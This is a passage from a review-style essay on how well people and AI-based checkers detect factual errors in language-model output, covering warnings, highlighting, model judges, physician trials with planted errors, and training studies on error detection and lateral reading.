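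Both experiments were also short. Bo and colleagues warn of "alarm fatigue", in which people stop noticing a message that appears whether or not anything is wrong. ChatGPT already showed a warning of this kind in 2023, so regular users may have stopped noticing it by now.

### Highlights and prompts to check

The highlighting in Bo and colleagues' experiment may have done little for discrimination because it marked words by their probability, not their accuracy. The software coloured a word pink if GPT-4o had given it a probability below about 61%, and red if below about 37%. A low probability can mean that several wordings would do. A model writing the Suez passage might split the probability between "bought" and "acquired" but give the false date, 1882, a high probability. The software would then highlight the harmless verb and leave the error unmarked.

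Highlights based on a comparison with other documents should be more useful. Gosline, an MIT researcher, and a team at the consultancy Accenture tested such a tool on the firm's business researchers, who used a language model to summarise company profiles. As Stackpole describes in *To help improve the accuracy of generative AI, add speed bumps*, purple marked text that matched the prompt and information in databases, and orange marked statements that might be untrue. Blue text below the answer listed material from the prompt that the model had left out. The blue text is unusual among the aids in this section because it shows omissions, which readers can rarely detect from the answer alone.

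Some participants saw all three kinds of highlighting, some saw two and some saw none. The version with two worked best, helping people find errors and omissions without slowing them down much. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors* likewise reports better accuracy with no significant increase in time. But Stackpole's account covers only the errors people found, not the correct statements they removed, so it doesn't show that they got better at telling errors from correct statements.

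The participants who benefited were no more likely than the others to say that the highlights had made them more accurate. Gosline sees this as a sign that people overestimate their ability to find errors. A company therefore can't evaluate such a tool by asking its users whether it helps.

A highlight that marks only some sentences may lead people to skip the rest. Researchers at the Korean university KAIST tried to avoid this with a tool called Thinking-box, which gives readers a prompt to check each sentence but no verdict. In their study of 16 people, *LLM-box vs Thinking-box* (2026), the prompts significantly improved people's ability to filter out distorted claims but took more time and mental effort than a model's verdicts. The researchers hope the prompts will build a lasting habit of checking, but a comparison of interfaces with 16 users can't show that.

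Kim and colleagues suggest highlighting contradictions within an answer. Their participants accepted most wrong answers even when the explanations contradicted themselves, so such a tool could help. Unlike a low-probability word, a contradiction means at least one statement is wrong, and readers can confirm the contradiction from the answer alone.

### A button that checks the answer

In an experiment by Liao and Sundar, published in September 2026, 477 people tried what they believed was a new AI health assistant. The assistant gave each of them false information, such as the claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy, in either a more or a less conversational style. The researchers also varied the verification aid. Some participants saw a small warning icon, some had to click a button to check the answer before they could continue, some could choose to click such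 a button, and some had no aid.

According to McVerry, the icon alone did not reduce trust. Nearly half of the people who could click a button did so, and trust fell only among them. They were also less likely to accept the false claims.

The people who chose to click may have been more sceptical from the start, so their lower trust is only weak evidence that checking reduces trust. The required button is a better test because the researchers decided who had to use it. But the assistant was always wrong, so the experiment could not measure false alarms. A button that made people doubt everything would have produced the same result as one that helped them identify errors.

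The icon's failure also seems to conflict with Nahar and colleagues' result, but the warnings differed in important ways. Nahar and colleagues put a full sentence beside each of 18 answers, while Liao and Sundar used an icon in a single exchange. A small sign on a screen may not have the same effect as a written warning.

### A trial of colour ratings with physicians

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial from June 2026 that tested a more informative aid on people with relevant expertise. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output in place of one's own judgement or other evidence. The same team had already tested whether wrong recommendations harm physicians' diagnoses in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained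 Physicians*.

The new trial had 72 physicians, all trained in using AI. Each assessed six written cases and could open a ChatGPT-5.1 recommendation for every case. The researchers had put clinically significant errors into three of the six recommendations.

The control group saw only the recommendations. The treatment group also saw two cues. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, which was meant to set realistic expectations. The second was a numerical rating and a traffic light for the recommendation in each case. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's copy of the trial's registration, the researchers planned to have Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each rate their confidence in the recommendation, and the software would average the three ratings. The light would be red if the average was below ChatGPT's test accuracy, orange if it was above that but below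 100%, and green only at 100%.

Reviewers who did not know which group each physician was in scored the diagnostic reasoning on the range of diagnoses considered, the findings for and against them, the final diagnosis and the next steps. The treatment group scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.4 to 13.9. The cues probably helped, but the benefit could be anything from barely noticeable to large.

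The trial can't show which cue caused the effect, because the treatment group always saw both. The first cue was the same for every case, so it was a kind of general warning. Only the second could help a physician decide which recommendations to distrust. Separating their effects would take two more groups, one shown only the first cue and the other only the second.

The overall score also combines cases with right and wrong recommendations. Suppose the cues raised scores by 20 points when the recommendation was wrong, but made physicians doubt good advice and so lowered scores by 5 points when it was right. With three cases of each kind, the average gain would be 7.5 points, close to the actual result. If only 10% of recommendations were wrong, the average would instead fall by 2.5 points. But if the cues did no harm when the recommendation was right, they would help at any error rate. A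 hospital would need separate scores for right and wrong recommendations to know whether to expect a gain or a loss.

The errors may also have been easier for the three models to detect than natural ones, because people had inserted them on purpose and the models were not especially likely to share them. When ChatGPT makes a mistake of its own, Claude and Gemini may make the same one, and GPT-5.1 is especially likely to. The light beside a wrong diagnosis could then be orange or even green.

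### Models as fault-finders

A model can also look for specific faults instead of giving a rating. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to write critiques of summaries, and people who had the critiques found about 50% more flaws. This was encouraging, given that models were much weaker then. Two years later, in *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses* (2024), Kamoi and colleagues tested the leading models on ReaLMistake, a set of mistakes made by other models. The leading models had a very low hit rate (recall).

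Models have since improved a great deal. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol on several collections of text with known errors. They gave the model the text to judge and the original request, plus the source document when the task was to compare the text with a source. The table gives some of the results.

| Error to find | Collection | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
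|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong fact in an answer | HADTest | 72% | 12% |
| An invented thing or attribute in an answer | HADTest | 92% | 7% |
| A claim the source contradicts or does not support | RAGTruth | 94% | 29% |
| A contradiction in a document | ContraDoc | 69% | 13% |
| A contradiction in step-by-step reasoning | ROSCOE | 37% | 7% |

The first row is the closest to the Suez passage. For that collection, GPT-4o put one factual error into each faulty answer, and two people confirmed each error. GPT-6 Sol found 72% of the wrong facts, much better than most people did in earlier sections, though they judged different texts. It did worst on contradictions in reasoning, missing almost two-thirds of them.

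Liu and colleagues also tested five "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted verdict without an explanation. They are very cheap. The cheapest, Perplexity Decider, judged all 9,852 items in the study for 21 cents, compared with about $31 for GPT-6 Sol.

On RAGTruth, the two models scored equally on the study's main measure, which averages the share of faulty texts and the share of sound texts judged correctly, but they made opposite kinds of mistake. GPT-6 Sol flagged texts more readily than Perplexity Decider, which caught 69% of the faulty texts and wrongly flagged 3% of the sound ones. If 50 of 1,000 summaries contained an error, GPT-6 Sol would find about 47 of them but also flag about 274 sound summaries. Perplexity Decider would find 34 and wrongly flag 30.

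Errors that blend into the text were harder to find. Perplexity Decider found 96% of the RAGTruth answers with three or more marked errors, but 57% of those with one. It caught 91% of the contradictions created by adding a sentence to a document, but only 32% of those created by replacing one. GPT-6 Sol was less affected by the number of errors and found 91% of the RAGTruth answers with one error.

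A judge's stated confidence helps only a little in deciding whether to believe its verdict. GPT-6 Sol stated a confidence of at least 90% in 88% of its judgements, and those judgements included 69% of its mistakes. Liu and colleagues asked it for a verdict with no explanation, so it might do better if it wrote out its reasons.

Cheaper specialised detectors can do much worse. In *Confabulations from ACL Publications (CAP)*, Sinha, Gamba and colleagues (2025) collected more than 7,000 answers to questions about scientific papers, in nine languages, and labelled each for fluency and factual accuracy. They tested six methods for detecting answers that were fluent but false, and most versions of these methods performed close to chance or worse. The answers came from small, older models, whose mistakes should, if anything, be easier to spot than a current chatbot's.

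### What model judges prefer

Model judges often compare two answers and pick the better one. Style can affect their choice, as it can with paid graders. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, showed models pairs of answers, one of which was known to be better. They changed something about the presentation, counted how many verdicts changed, and subtracted the number that changed when they repeated the same question unaltered.

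Some of the best-known biases of models used as judges have nearly disappeared. Swapping the order of the answers changed 37% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's verdicts and 21% of GPT-4o's, but only 1% to 6% for five judges from 2026. GPT-3.5 Turbo also tended to prefer padded answers. The 2026 judges penalised padding so heavily that adding repetitive sentences to the better answer changed 10% to 19% of their verdicts.

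Whether a judge prefers longer or shorter answers still depends on the model. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that three judges, including Llama, preferred answers with added filler, while Claude slightly preferred shorter ones and GPT-4o was close to neutral. When the shorter answer was incomplete, all of them usually preferred the longer one, as a good judge should.

Tone had the largest effect in Lukassen and colleagues' tests, which used pairs of correct answers to maths and science questions, one clearer than the other. When the clearer answer was rewritten in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, the 2026 judges chose it 55 to 77 percentage points less often. One angry version began, "Seriously? Do I have to spell it out for you?" A verdict that depends this heavily on tone is a poor guide to which of two answers is true, although many people would also prefer the calmer answer,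 and the rewriting may have made the explanations less clear.

The 2026 judges also disfavoured answers with an added citation, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo had favoured them. The citations were all invented, so the 2026 judges may have been right. Without a test that uses real citations, we can't tell whether they detect false citations or penalise all citations.

Lukassen and colleagues tested whether judges notice bad reasoning, and the 2026 models overlooked only 2 to 10 cases in 100, compared with 35 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. But the bad reasoning was absurd, such as an explanation of the price of a pen that involved unicorn horns and the square root of a dragon's scale. We can therefore infer little from these results about how a judge would handle a sensible-looking proof with one invalid step.

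Telling judges about these biases may help. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) reports that, on factual questions with clear answers, prompts describing a bias or asking the judge to correct for it worked as well as or better than ordinary prompts and specially trained bias detectors. But Lukassen and colleagues told every judge to ignore the order of the answers, and all eight decision models they tested still changed their verdicts when the order changed.

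The simplest precaution for someone checking a text with a second model is to ask it for the specific claims that may be false and the evidence against each, rather than which answer is better or how good an answer is. The reader can then look up the evidence and ignore the model's assessment of the prose.

This precaution matters because a wrong verdict can override a reader's own knowledge. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust. On later scans, very experienced radiologists were right 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

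### When checkers make the same mistakes

Using several checkers seems an obvious way to deal with an unreliable one. Suppose that three checkers each miss 30% of errors. If their misses are independent, the chance that all three miss the same error is:

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027

Three checkers that each miss 30% of errors will together miss only 2.7% if their misses are independent. But if they always miss the same errors, they will still miss 30% together, because the second and third checkers catch nothing that the first missed.

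False alarms combine too. If each checker also flags 10% of correct claims, the share of correct claims rejected depends on how many flags it takes to reject a claim.

| Checkers | Errors missed | Correct claims flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One | 30% | 10% |
| Three independent, any one flag counts | 2.7% | 27.1% |
| Three independent, two flags needed | 21.6% | 2.8% |
| Three identical, either rule | 30% | 10% |

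Independent checkers help a reader tell wrong text from correct text, whether the reader acts on any flag or only when two checkers flag the text. Acting on any flag suits a reader who must not miss an error. Requiring two reduces false alarms, which is better for a reader with little time to deal with them.

Real checkers fall somewhere between independent and identical. Suppose that 20 of every 100 errors repeat mistakes common in the text all three models were trained on, so all three miss them. Each model also independently misses one in eight of the other 80. Each model then misses 30 errors, and about 20 get past all three, compared with about 3 if all their misses were independent. Adding a fourth or a tenth model of the same kind would hardly reduce that 20, because every such model would miss almost all of the remaining errors.

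Liu and colleagues' results show how much the overlap between two models' mistakes can vary. On contradictions in documents and reasoning, Perplexity Decider was wrong about 20% of the time and GPT-6 Sol about 18%, going by their published error rates. Both were wrong on between 11% and 13% of items, compared with about 4% if their mistakes had been independent. When the task was to check a text against its source, both were wrong on 4% of items, and independent mistakes would have given about 3%. One reason for the small overlap is that most of GPT-6 Sol's mistakes on that task were false alarms and most of Perplexity Decider's were misses.

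The benefit of combining models also depended on the kind of error. For each kind, Liu and colleagues took a majority vote of the three best decision models. This was about one point better than the best single model for false and invented facts, but worse for the other kinds. Passing only the best model's least confident judgements to another model worked better, with gains of 1.9 to 3.3 points on facts and comparisons with a source. It gave no gain on contradictions, where the models tended to fail on the same cases.

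Models from different companies aren't necessarily independent. Five of the eight decision models in Lukassen and colleagues' study are versions of Qwen, a family of open-weight models, although they come from four developers. Even judges of different designs tended to change their verdicts on the same items. Lukassen and colleagues estimated how easily each item changed a verdict, and their estimates for the decision models had a correlation of 0.95 with those for the 2026 judges that write explanations.

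Giving checkers different evidence is a more promising way to make their mistakes differ. Three models that check the Suez passage using only what they learned in training could all make the same error about when Britain bought the shares. If one of them is given the text of the 1875 agreement, it can check the date against that text instead, and quote it for the reader to confirm.

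## Whether training people has worked so far

A second model or a coloured highlight helps readers only while they have it, whereas training is supposed to leave them better at finding errors by themselves. To show that it does, a trial has to teach people to find false claims and invalid steps in fluent text. It also has to measure sensitivity, because a course that only makes people suspicious does no more than a warning. Finally, it has to test people some time after the lessons, on material they haven't practised with.

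No published trial seems to do all of this with text from language models. Only a few trials from 2025 and 2026 compare trained people with untrained ones, and the best-known study of trained people is not among them.

### Physicians with 20 hours of training

That study is *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, which Ihsan Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan between June and August 2025 and published in NEJM AI in April 2026. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each then had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use ordinary medical references and, if they wished, open a recommendation from GPT-4o.

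The researchers randomly split the physicians into two groups of 22. One group got GPT-4o's six recommendations unaltered, and the other got them with errors planted in three. *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes one of the errors. The patient was a 55-year-old woman with drooping eyelids, trouble swallowing and weakness that got worse during the day, and her blood contained antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis. The altered recommendation gave the diagnosis as ALS instead and cited an electrical test of her muscles that appeared nowhere in the case.

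Three physicians marked the answers without knowing who had received which advice. Diagnostic reasoning scores averaged 84.9% in the group with sound advice and 73.3% in the group with faulty advice. After statistical adjustment the difference was 14.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.3 to 19.7 in the preprint. The top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and 76.1% with faulty advice.

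Those averages include three cases in which both groups saw the same sound advice. If the groups did equally well on these, the gap on the other three would have been about 28 points. Only about 70% of the physicians consulted GPT-4o, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the effect on those who read the faulty advice was presumably larger.

Wrong advice very probably still misleads trained physicians, even when it contradicts the case in front of them. But the trial can't show whether the course helped, because everyone took it. If untrained physicians would have lost 25 points, the course prevented almost half of the loss. If they would have lost 14 points, as the trained physicians did, it made no difference. If they would have lost only 8, it made things worse, perhaps by encouraging physicians to use the model more.

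Ashoo (2026) writes in *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* that the trial found AI-literacy training made no difference to automation bias, but the trial could not have shown this because it had no untrained group. Bihorac gets this right. A figure from another study can't replace the missing group. Ashoo reports that junior clinicians in a September 2026 study caught only 15.8% of the hallucinations in medical information from GPT-4o, but their task and scoring were different. Qazi and colleagues' later trial of colour ratings doesn't help either, because all of its physicians had training too.

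### What access to a model did for trained physicians

The same team had already tested sound advice in a trial reported in *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*. Sixty physicians took AI training and then worked through up to six cases. Half of the physicians had a language model and half had only conventional resources. Among the 58 who finished, those with the model averaged 71.4% and those without it 42.6%, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points. The two groups took about the same time per case.

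This result makes the 14-point gap harder to interpret. In the trial with planted errors, one group had sound advice for six cases and the other for three. A physician who spotted every faulty recommendation would still have had to solve three cases without help. If sound advice raises scores by 27.5 points per case, lacking it in half the cases would lower the average by about 14 points, the same as the observed gap.

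The match may be a coincidence, because the cases and the physicians were different. Still, some of the gap could come from missing help rather than misleading advice. Separating the two would require a third group with no access to GPT-4o. A 2023 study led by Sarah Jabbour did have an unaided baseline. Bihorac reports that 457 US clinicians were 11.3 points less accurate when they saw systematically biased AI predictions than when they worked alone. This is better evidence that bad advice does harm, although the predictions didn't come from a chatbot and the study wasn't about training.

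The 27.5-point gain in the Pakistani trial may not all be due to the training. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar trial with 50 US physicians who had no special training. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, their median score was 76% with a model and 74% without one, while the model alone scored 16 points above the unaided physicians. The untrained physicians who used the model thus got about an eighth of the benefit available from it. In the Pakistani trial, the model alone scored 11.5 points above the trained physicians who used it, so they got about 70% of the available benefit.

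But the trials took place in different countries, and the unaided physicians in Pakistan scored much lower, so they had more room to improve. Even if the training did produce the difference, it may have done so by teaching people to follow the model. Someone who copied every recommendation would get the full benefit without catching any errors.

Students show a similar mixture of help and harm. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) gave 185 second-year medical students a lecture on what AI can and can't do. The students ranked possible diagnoses for a case, consulted a chatbot and ranked them again. Accuracy improved for 65 students, got worse for 26 and stayed the same for 94. Both the students who improved and those who got worse rated the chatbot as more influential than the students who didn't change did, so they apparently noticed its influence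 but couldn't tell whether it had made their answers better.

Every student got the lecture, so this exercise can't show what effect the lecture had. Some of the improvement may not be due to the chatbot either, because the gains were largest among students who started badly, and people who do badly on a first attempt tend to do better on a second anyway.

### Trials with an untrained group

Puppart and Aru (2025) did include an untrained group in their study, *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*. They randomly chose some high-school students to read a text about how ChatGPT works, what its limits are and how to use it. All the students then solved maths puzzles with suggestions from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong. Overall, students adopted the wrong suggestions 52.1% of the time. Reading the text didn't significantly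 reduce this, but it did make students ignore correct suggestions more often, so the result was worse than with no lesson.

A longer, more practical lesson had better results, though for a different skill. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) tested a two-hour workshop at a French middle school. Pupils learned why models make mistakes, then practised judging answers and improving prompts. Two days later, they and pupils who hadn't attended solved six science problems with a chatbot that mostly ran GPT-4o mini. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, but three of the prompts left out information the chatbot needed.

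| Behaviour or score | Workshop (76 pupils) | No workshop (40 pupils) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a poor prompt | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Accepted a good prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting a poor prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| d′ for telling good prompts from poor ones | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| Final score out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

The difference in d′ between the two groups could be due to chance, and response bias was about the same in both. The clearest difference was that pupils who had attended the training were twice as likely to ask a follow-up question after accepting a poor prompt. Their judgments of whether an answer was correct also depended more on the quality of the prompt, as they should have.

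Some of this may reflect differences between the pupils. Which classes attended depended on the school's timetable, and 27 pupils who attended the workshop then missed the test. More importantly, a bad prompt tends to produce a vague or incomplete answer, which is easier to notice than a confident false one. Clerc and colleagues say that the workshop did not cover checking facts against outside sources.

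Lessons in prompting can also improve a conversation without making the user better at judging it. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) studied people doing a ranking task with a chatbot that tended to repeat their mistakes. After users took a lesson on AI literacy and prompting, the chatbot repeated their wrong rankings less often and gave better advice. But users' errors still appeared in its answers, and when they did, both the advice and the users' final results were worse.

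*Telling Students to Evaluate Does Not Make It Happen* (Fan and Chang, 2026) describes the trial that comes closest to testing error detection, a Chinese study of 744 undergraduates. The students wrote four graded reports of 2,500 to 3,000 words, one a week, and the researchers randomly assigned each student a way of dividing the work with a model. Afterwards, all the students looked for errors in a new AI-written report of about 1,200 words, which contained 12 planted faults: four false or misrepresented citations, four logical fallacies and four conclusions that didn't match the evidence. A fault counted as caught only if the student explained what was wrong.

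| How students had written the four reports | Planted errors caught |
|---|---|
| AI drafted, student evaluated and revised | 61.2% |
| Student drafted, AI evaluated, student revised | 52.5% |
| Student drafted, AI revised, student accepted or rejected each change | 50.8% |
| Student did everything without AI | 51.1% |

Students who had spent four weeks looking for faults in complete AI drafts caught about 1.2 more errors out of 12 than those who had worked alone, a gain of about ten percentage points. They still missed between four and five. Fan and Chang adjusted for correct passages that students wrongly marked, so indiscriminate marking doesn't explain the gain. The gain appeared for all three kinds of fault, though four items of each kind are too few to compare the kinds reliably.

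Practice at judging a model's work did not always help. Students who had accepted or rejected individual changes were no better at finding errors than those who had never used AI. This may be because the model had already picked out the passages, so the students never had to search. The two groups also differed in how much AI-written text they had read, which is another possible explanation, and the trial's data can't separate the two.

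Even in the successful group, some students asked the model to make the judgement they were supposed to make themselves, in 28% of their prompts on average. Students who said they usually relied on AI in this way caught fewer errors, whichever group they were in. Students' satisfaction with their own work was unrelated to the number of errors they caught.

Fan and Chang suggest that people need explicit lessons in finding errors, and that practice as an evaluator is no substitute. Nobody in the trial had such lessons, so their effect was not tested. The successful group improved through practice alone, which seems to be evidence against the claim that practice is no substitute. The test came immediately after the fourth report and used the same sort of document, so it is unknown whether the improvement lasts or carries over to other text, such as a chatbot's medical advice.

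### Teaching the subject instead

Some of the skill may be knowing the subject. Waldock, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *Which curriculum components do medical students find most helpful for evaluating AI*, asked 148 final-year students at Imperial College London to judge GPT-3.5's answers to ten exam questions, five of which were wrong. On average across the questions, the students called 71% of the wrong answers wrong, but also 43% of the right ones, which gives a d′ of roughly 0.7. When asked which teaching had helped, they mostly named pathology and case-based classes. Only 5% of those who answered a question about prompt engineering for clinical work knew what it was.

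This was a survey, and students may not know what helped them. Bihorac describes a Chinese trial that provides better evidence that a way of teaching can have a lasting effect, although it measured diagnosis, not error detection. Some medical students practised with an AI that asked them to explain their reasoning and gave no answers. A week after losing access to it, 24.6% of them solved a difficult case, compared with 14.4% of those whose AI had given answers on request and 9% of those who practised without AI. The researchers randomly assigned 496 students but analysed only 389, and the result is based on a single case.

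### Learning to recognise machine-written text

Researchers have more experience training people to tell whether a machine wrote a text than training them to find errors. The two skills differ, but the experiments still show something about how people learn from short lessons.

In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) showed people stories, news articles and recipes, about half written by humans and half by GPT-3. Untrained people did no better than chance at telling them apart. The researchers then tried three kinds of brief training on 1,170 new participants. One group read instructions to ignore grammar and style and look for repetition and factual mistakes. Another guessed who or what wrote each of three practice texts, and got the answer with an explanation after each guess. The last group did the same with pairs of texts. The table averages results across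 stories, news articles and recipes. Its third column is calculated from the published hit rates and the share of texts that people called human.

| Training | Machine texts identified | Human texts called machine-written | All verdicts correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 35% | 50% |
| Instructions | 39% | 35% | 52% |
| Three examples | 50% | 39% | 55% |
| Three pairs | 50% | 45% | 53% |

Training with examples and training with pairs raised the hit rate by the same amount. With pairs, most of the rise came from people calling more texts machine-written, whether or not they were. Sensitivity (d′), which measures how well people tell the two kinds of text apart, reached only about 0.13 with pairs, compared with about 0.27 with examples. Only training with examples significantly improved overall accuracy, and even it had no significant effect on stories, news or recipes individually.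 It also made people more confident, raising the share of "definitely" answers from about 50% to 65%, while accuracy rose by five points.

More practice can help. *Real or Fake Text?* (Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues, 2023) describes a game in which players read a passage one sentence at a time and try to spot where a model took over from the human author. They chose the exact sentence 23.4% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. Players came from two sections of a university course on AI. One section got basic instructions and a fixed amount of course credit, and its scores didn't improve with practice. Scores did improve in the other section, which got a detailed guide with annotated examples and credit that depended on its scores.

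Both sections found out the right answer after every round, so feedback alone was evidently not enough. Because of the study's design, it is unclear whether the guide, the incentive or both made the difference. Players who said they had read the guide scored higher, but they may also have been more motivated.

What these players learned is now mostly useless. The text they judged came from GPT-2 and other models of its generation, and a typical giveaway was a recipe that told the cook to add cream that wasn't in the ingredients. Clark and colleagues found that untrained people could correctly tell whether a person or a machine had written a story 62% of the time when the machine was GPT-2, and 48% of the time when it was GPT-3, which came out about a year later. Clues to authorship are often faults in a particular model. Developers try to remove those faults, and people who rely on the clues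 aren't told when they stop working.

Knowledge of which factual errors are most common can also go out of date. Invented references, for example, have become rarer in some systems. But the method of checking a claim is the same whichever model wrote it. A reader who looks up the date in the Suez passage will find the mistake.

### Lessons in lateral reading

Lateral reading, which means leaving a text to see what other sources say, is closer to the skill readers need, and several trials have shown that people can learn it. *Improving college students' fact-checking strategies through lateral reading instruction* (Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues, 2021) compared 136 students whose civics course included lessons in lateral reading with 94 in ordinary sections of the course, matched by instructor. At the end of the course, those who had taken the lessons were more likely to check other sources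 and to judge correctly how far to trust online content.

In a larger study, *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* (2022), Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues trained teachers of ordinary high-school government classes in one US district to give six 50-minute lessons. The 271 students in those classes improved significantly more at judging online sources than 228 students in matched classes.

Neither study randomly assigned individual students or separated sensitivity from response bias. Lateral reading should improve sensitivity because it gives the reader new evidence that can count for or against a source. But a student could also score well on dubious websites just by learning that test websites are usually dubious.

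The lessons would also need to change to suit chatbots, because readers have to check a chatbot's answer claim by claim. Students who have learned to investigate an unfamiliar organisation may not think to check each claim in an answer from a product they use every day.

### The dispute over inoculation games

The clearest warning about how to measure training comes from a dispute about games such as *Bad News*. The player runs a fake news outlet and learns to use manipulative techniques, such as impersonating an expert, stirring up emotion or spreading a conspiracy theory. A weak dose of misinformation is supposed to build resistance, as a vaccine does. In many experiments, people rated fake headlines as less reliable after playing the game than before.

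When people rate false headlines lower after training, the result is ambiguous, because their ratings of real headlines may have fallen just as much. Early tests often included only a few real headlines, which made this hard to notice.

In *Gamified inoculation interventions do not improve discrimination between true and fake news*, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) reanalysed five earlier studies of *Bad News* and a similar game, *Go Viral!*. They treated each point on the rating scale as a possible cut-off and plotted the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at each one. Training that makes people better at telling real news from fake raises the whole curve, whereas training that only makes them more suspicious moves them along the same curve. When the real and fake items were comparable, the games only made players more inclined to call everything false.

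Defenders of the games replied with new data. Leder, Schellinger and colleagues (2024) reported that players became better at telling reliable from unreliable posts when the game included an exercise with feedback on their judgements. The paper's title, *Feedback exercises boost discernment of misinformation for gamified inoculation interventions*, suggests that the game alone was not enough. Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025) combined 33 experiments with about 37,000 participants in *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation*. They found that inoculation in general, including short videos as well as games, improved sensitivity without making people more suspicious overall. Sander van der Linden, who helped to create *Bad News*, is an author of both papers. This is no reason to dismiss them, but an independent trial would be more persuasive.

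The two sides may both be right, since a game without feedback could fail while the wider group of methods works on average. Training can make people more suspicious and also better at telling true from false. In *A digital media literacy intervention increases discernment between mainstream and false news* (Guess, Lerner and colleagues, 2020), people received a short list of tips for spotting false news. In the United States and in a highly educated sample in India, the tips reduced belief in false headlines and, by a smaller amount, in mainstream ones. Several weeks later, only the American group was still better at telling the two apart.

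Even if the defenders are entirely right, the games teach people to notice manipulation, and most chatbot errors don't involve any. Nothing in the Suez passage impersonates an expert or stirs up anger. The games are useful here mainly because researchers have followed their players for longer than anyone has followed people trained to check chatbots. In *Long-term effectiveness of inoculation against misinformation*, Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2021) found that the effect of *Bad News* on ratings of fake headlines lasted at least three months when they tested players regularly. Without regular tests, the effect was no longer significant after two months.

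## What a detection course would have to contain, and how to test it

Nobody has published a proven course in finding errors in fluent text, so anyone who wants one has to build it from partial evidence. Some parts can rest on experiments with readers. Others rest on experiments in which people searched bags, cells or screens of letters for something rare, which is similar to checking a mostly correct text but not the same task, and the remaining parts rest on inference. Suppose a health service wants to train 100 nurses to check patient leaflets drafted by a language model.

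### What to teach

The course should cover all eight kinds of error described earlier, from an invalid step to a false report of work done, because practice on one kind may not help with another. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students look for a T or an O among similar letters. They occasionally inserted an extra screen that contained a target, and showed the student where it was. When all the extra targets were the same letter, students found more of that letter but no more of the other. Nurses who practise only on invented citations may likewise get no better at noticing that a leaflet omits a side effect. This is an inference from a letter-search task, but it is easy to act on.

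The examples should come from the trainees' own field. The evidence for this is more direct, since the history and biology students in Cantor and Marsh's experiment missed fewer errors in their own subject. A few hours of lessons can't replace knowledge of the subject. Nurses should train on leaflets about conditions they treat, and someone who knows tax should check leaflets about tax.

Trainees also need to practise the checks until they do them without a reminder. Most participants in Yazan and colleagues' experiment looked something up for every question or for none, which suggests that checking is largely a habit. Nobody has shown that a course can create this habit in people who lack it. A reasonable target is to open the cited source and find the relevant passage 20 times in a row without prompting, though 20 is arbitrary.

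Some texts in the course should contain claims that a nurse could not confirm or refute. If trainees can settle every practice claim, they will learn to judge claims true or false even when they can't tell, and Marcoccia and colleagues showed that people with a chatbot readily stop answering "I don't know". Nurses should pass a text to someone who knows more if they can't settle a claim that the leaflet needs, or if good sources disagree and they can't tell why.

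A simple rule helps with less obvious cases. Passing a text on is worthwhile if:

chance that it is wrong × harm if it is wrong > cost of the expert's time

Suppose a nurse can check an answer with a pharmacist, whose time costs $50 per query. If there is a 5% chance that a dose is wrong and the estimated harm is $10,000, the expected loss is $500, so the nurse should ask. For a clinic's opening time, a 5% chance of an error with an estimated harm of $100 gives an expected loss of $5. That is less than the $50 query, so the nurse should just ring the clinic.

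### Texts in which style gives nothing away

Each practice item should have a true version and an equally fluent false version, and each trainee should see only one. One version of a leaflet might state that a vaccine's protection fell from about 96% to about 84% over several months, and the other that it stayed at about 96%. If the false versions were slightly less well written, trainees could score well by judging the prose, which is the habit the course is meant to break.

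Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *HalluPeer*, describe a way to produce such pairs in bulk. To test software that looks for false statements in peer reviews of scientific papers, they needed true and false versions of the same reviews. They sorted errors into nine broad kinds, such as wrong numbers and overgeneralisations, and then into much finer ones. A language model checked which kinds could naturally occur in a given sentence, so that wrong numbers, for example, went only into sentences that contained numbers. A model then rewrote the sentence to contain the error while keeping its style, and a further check discarded any rewrite that hadn't changed the meaning.

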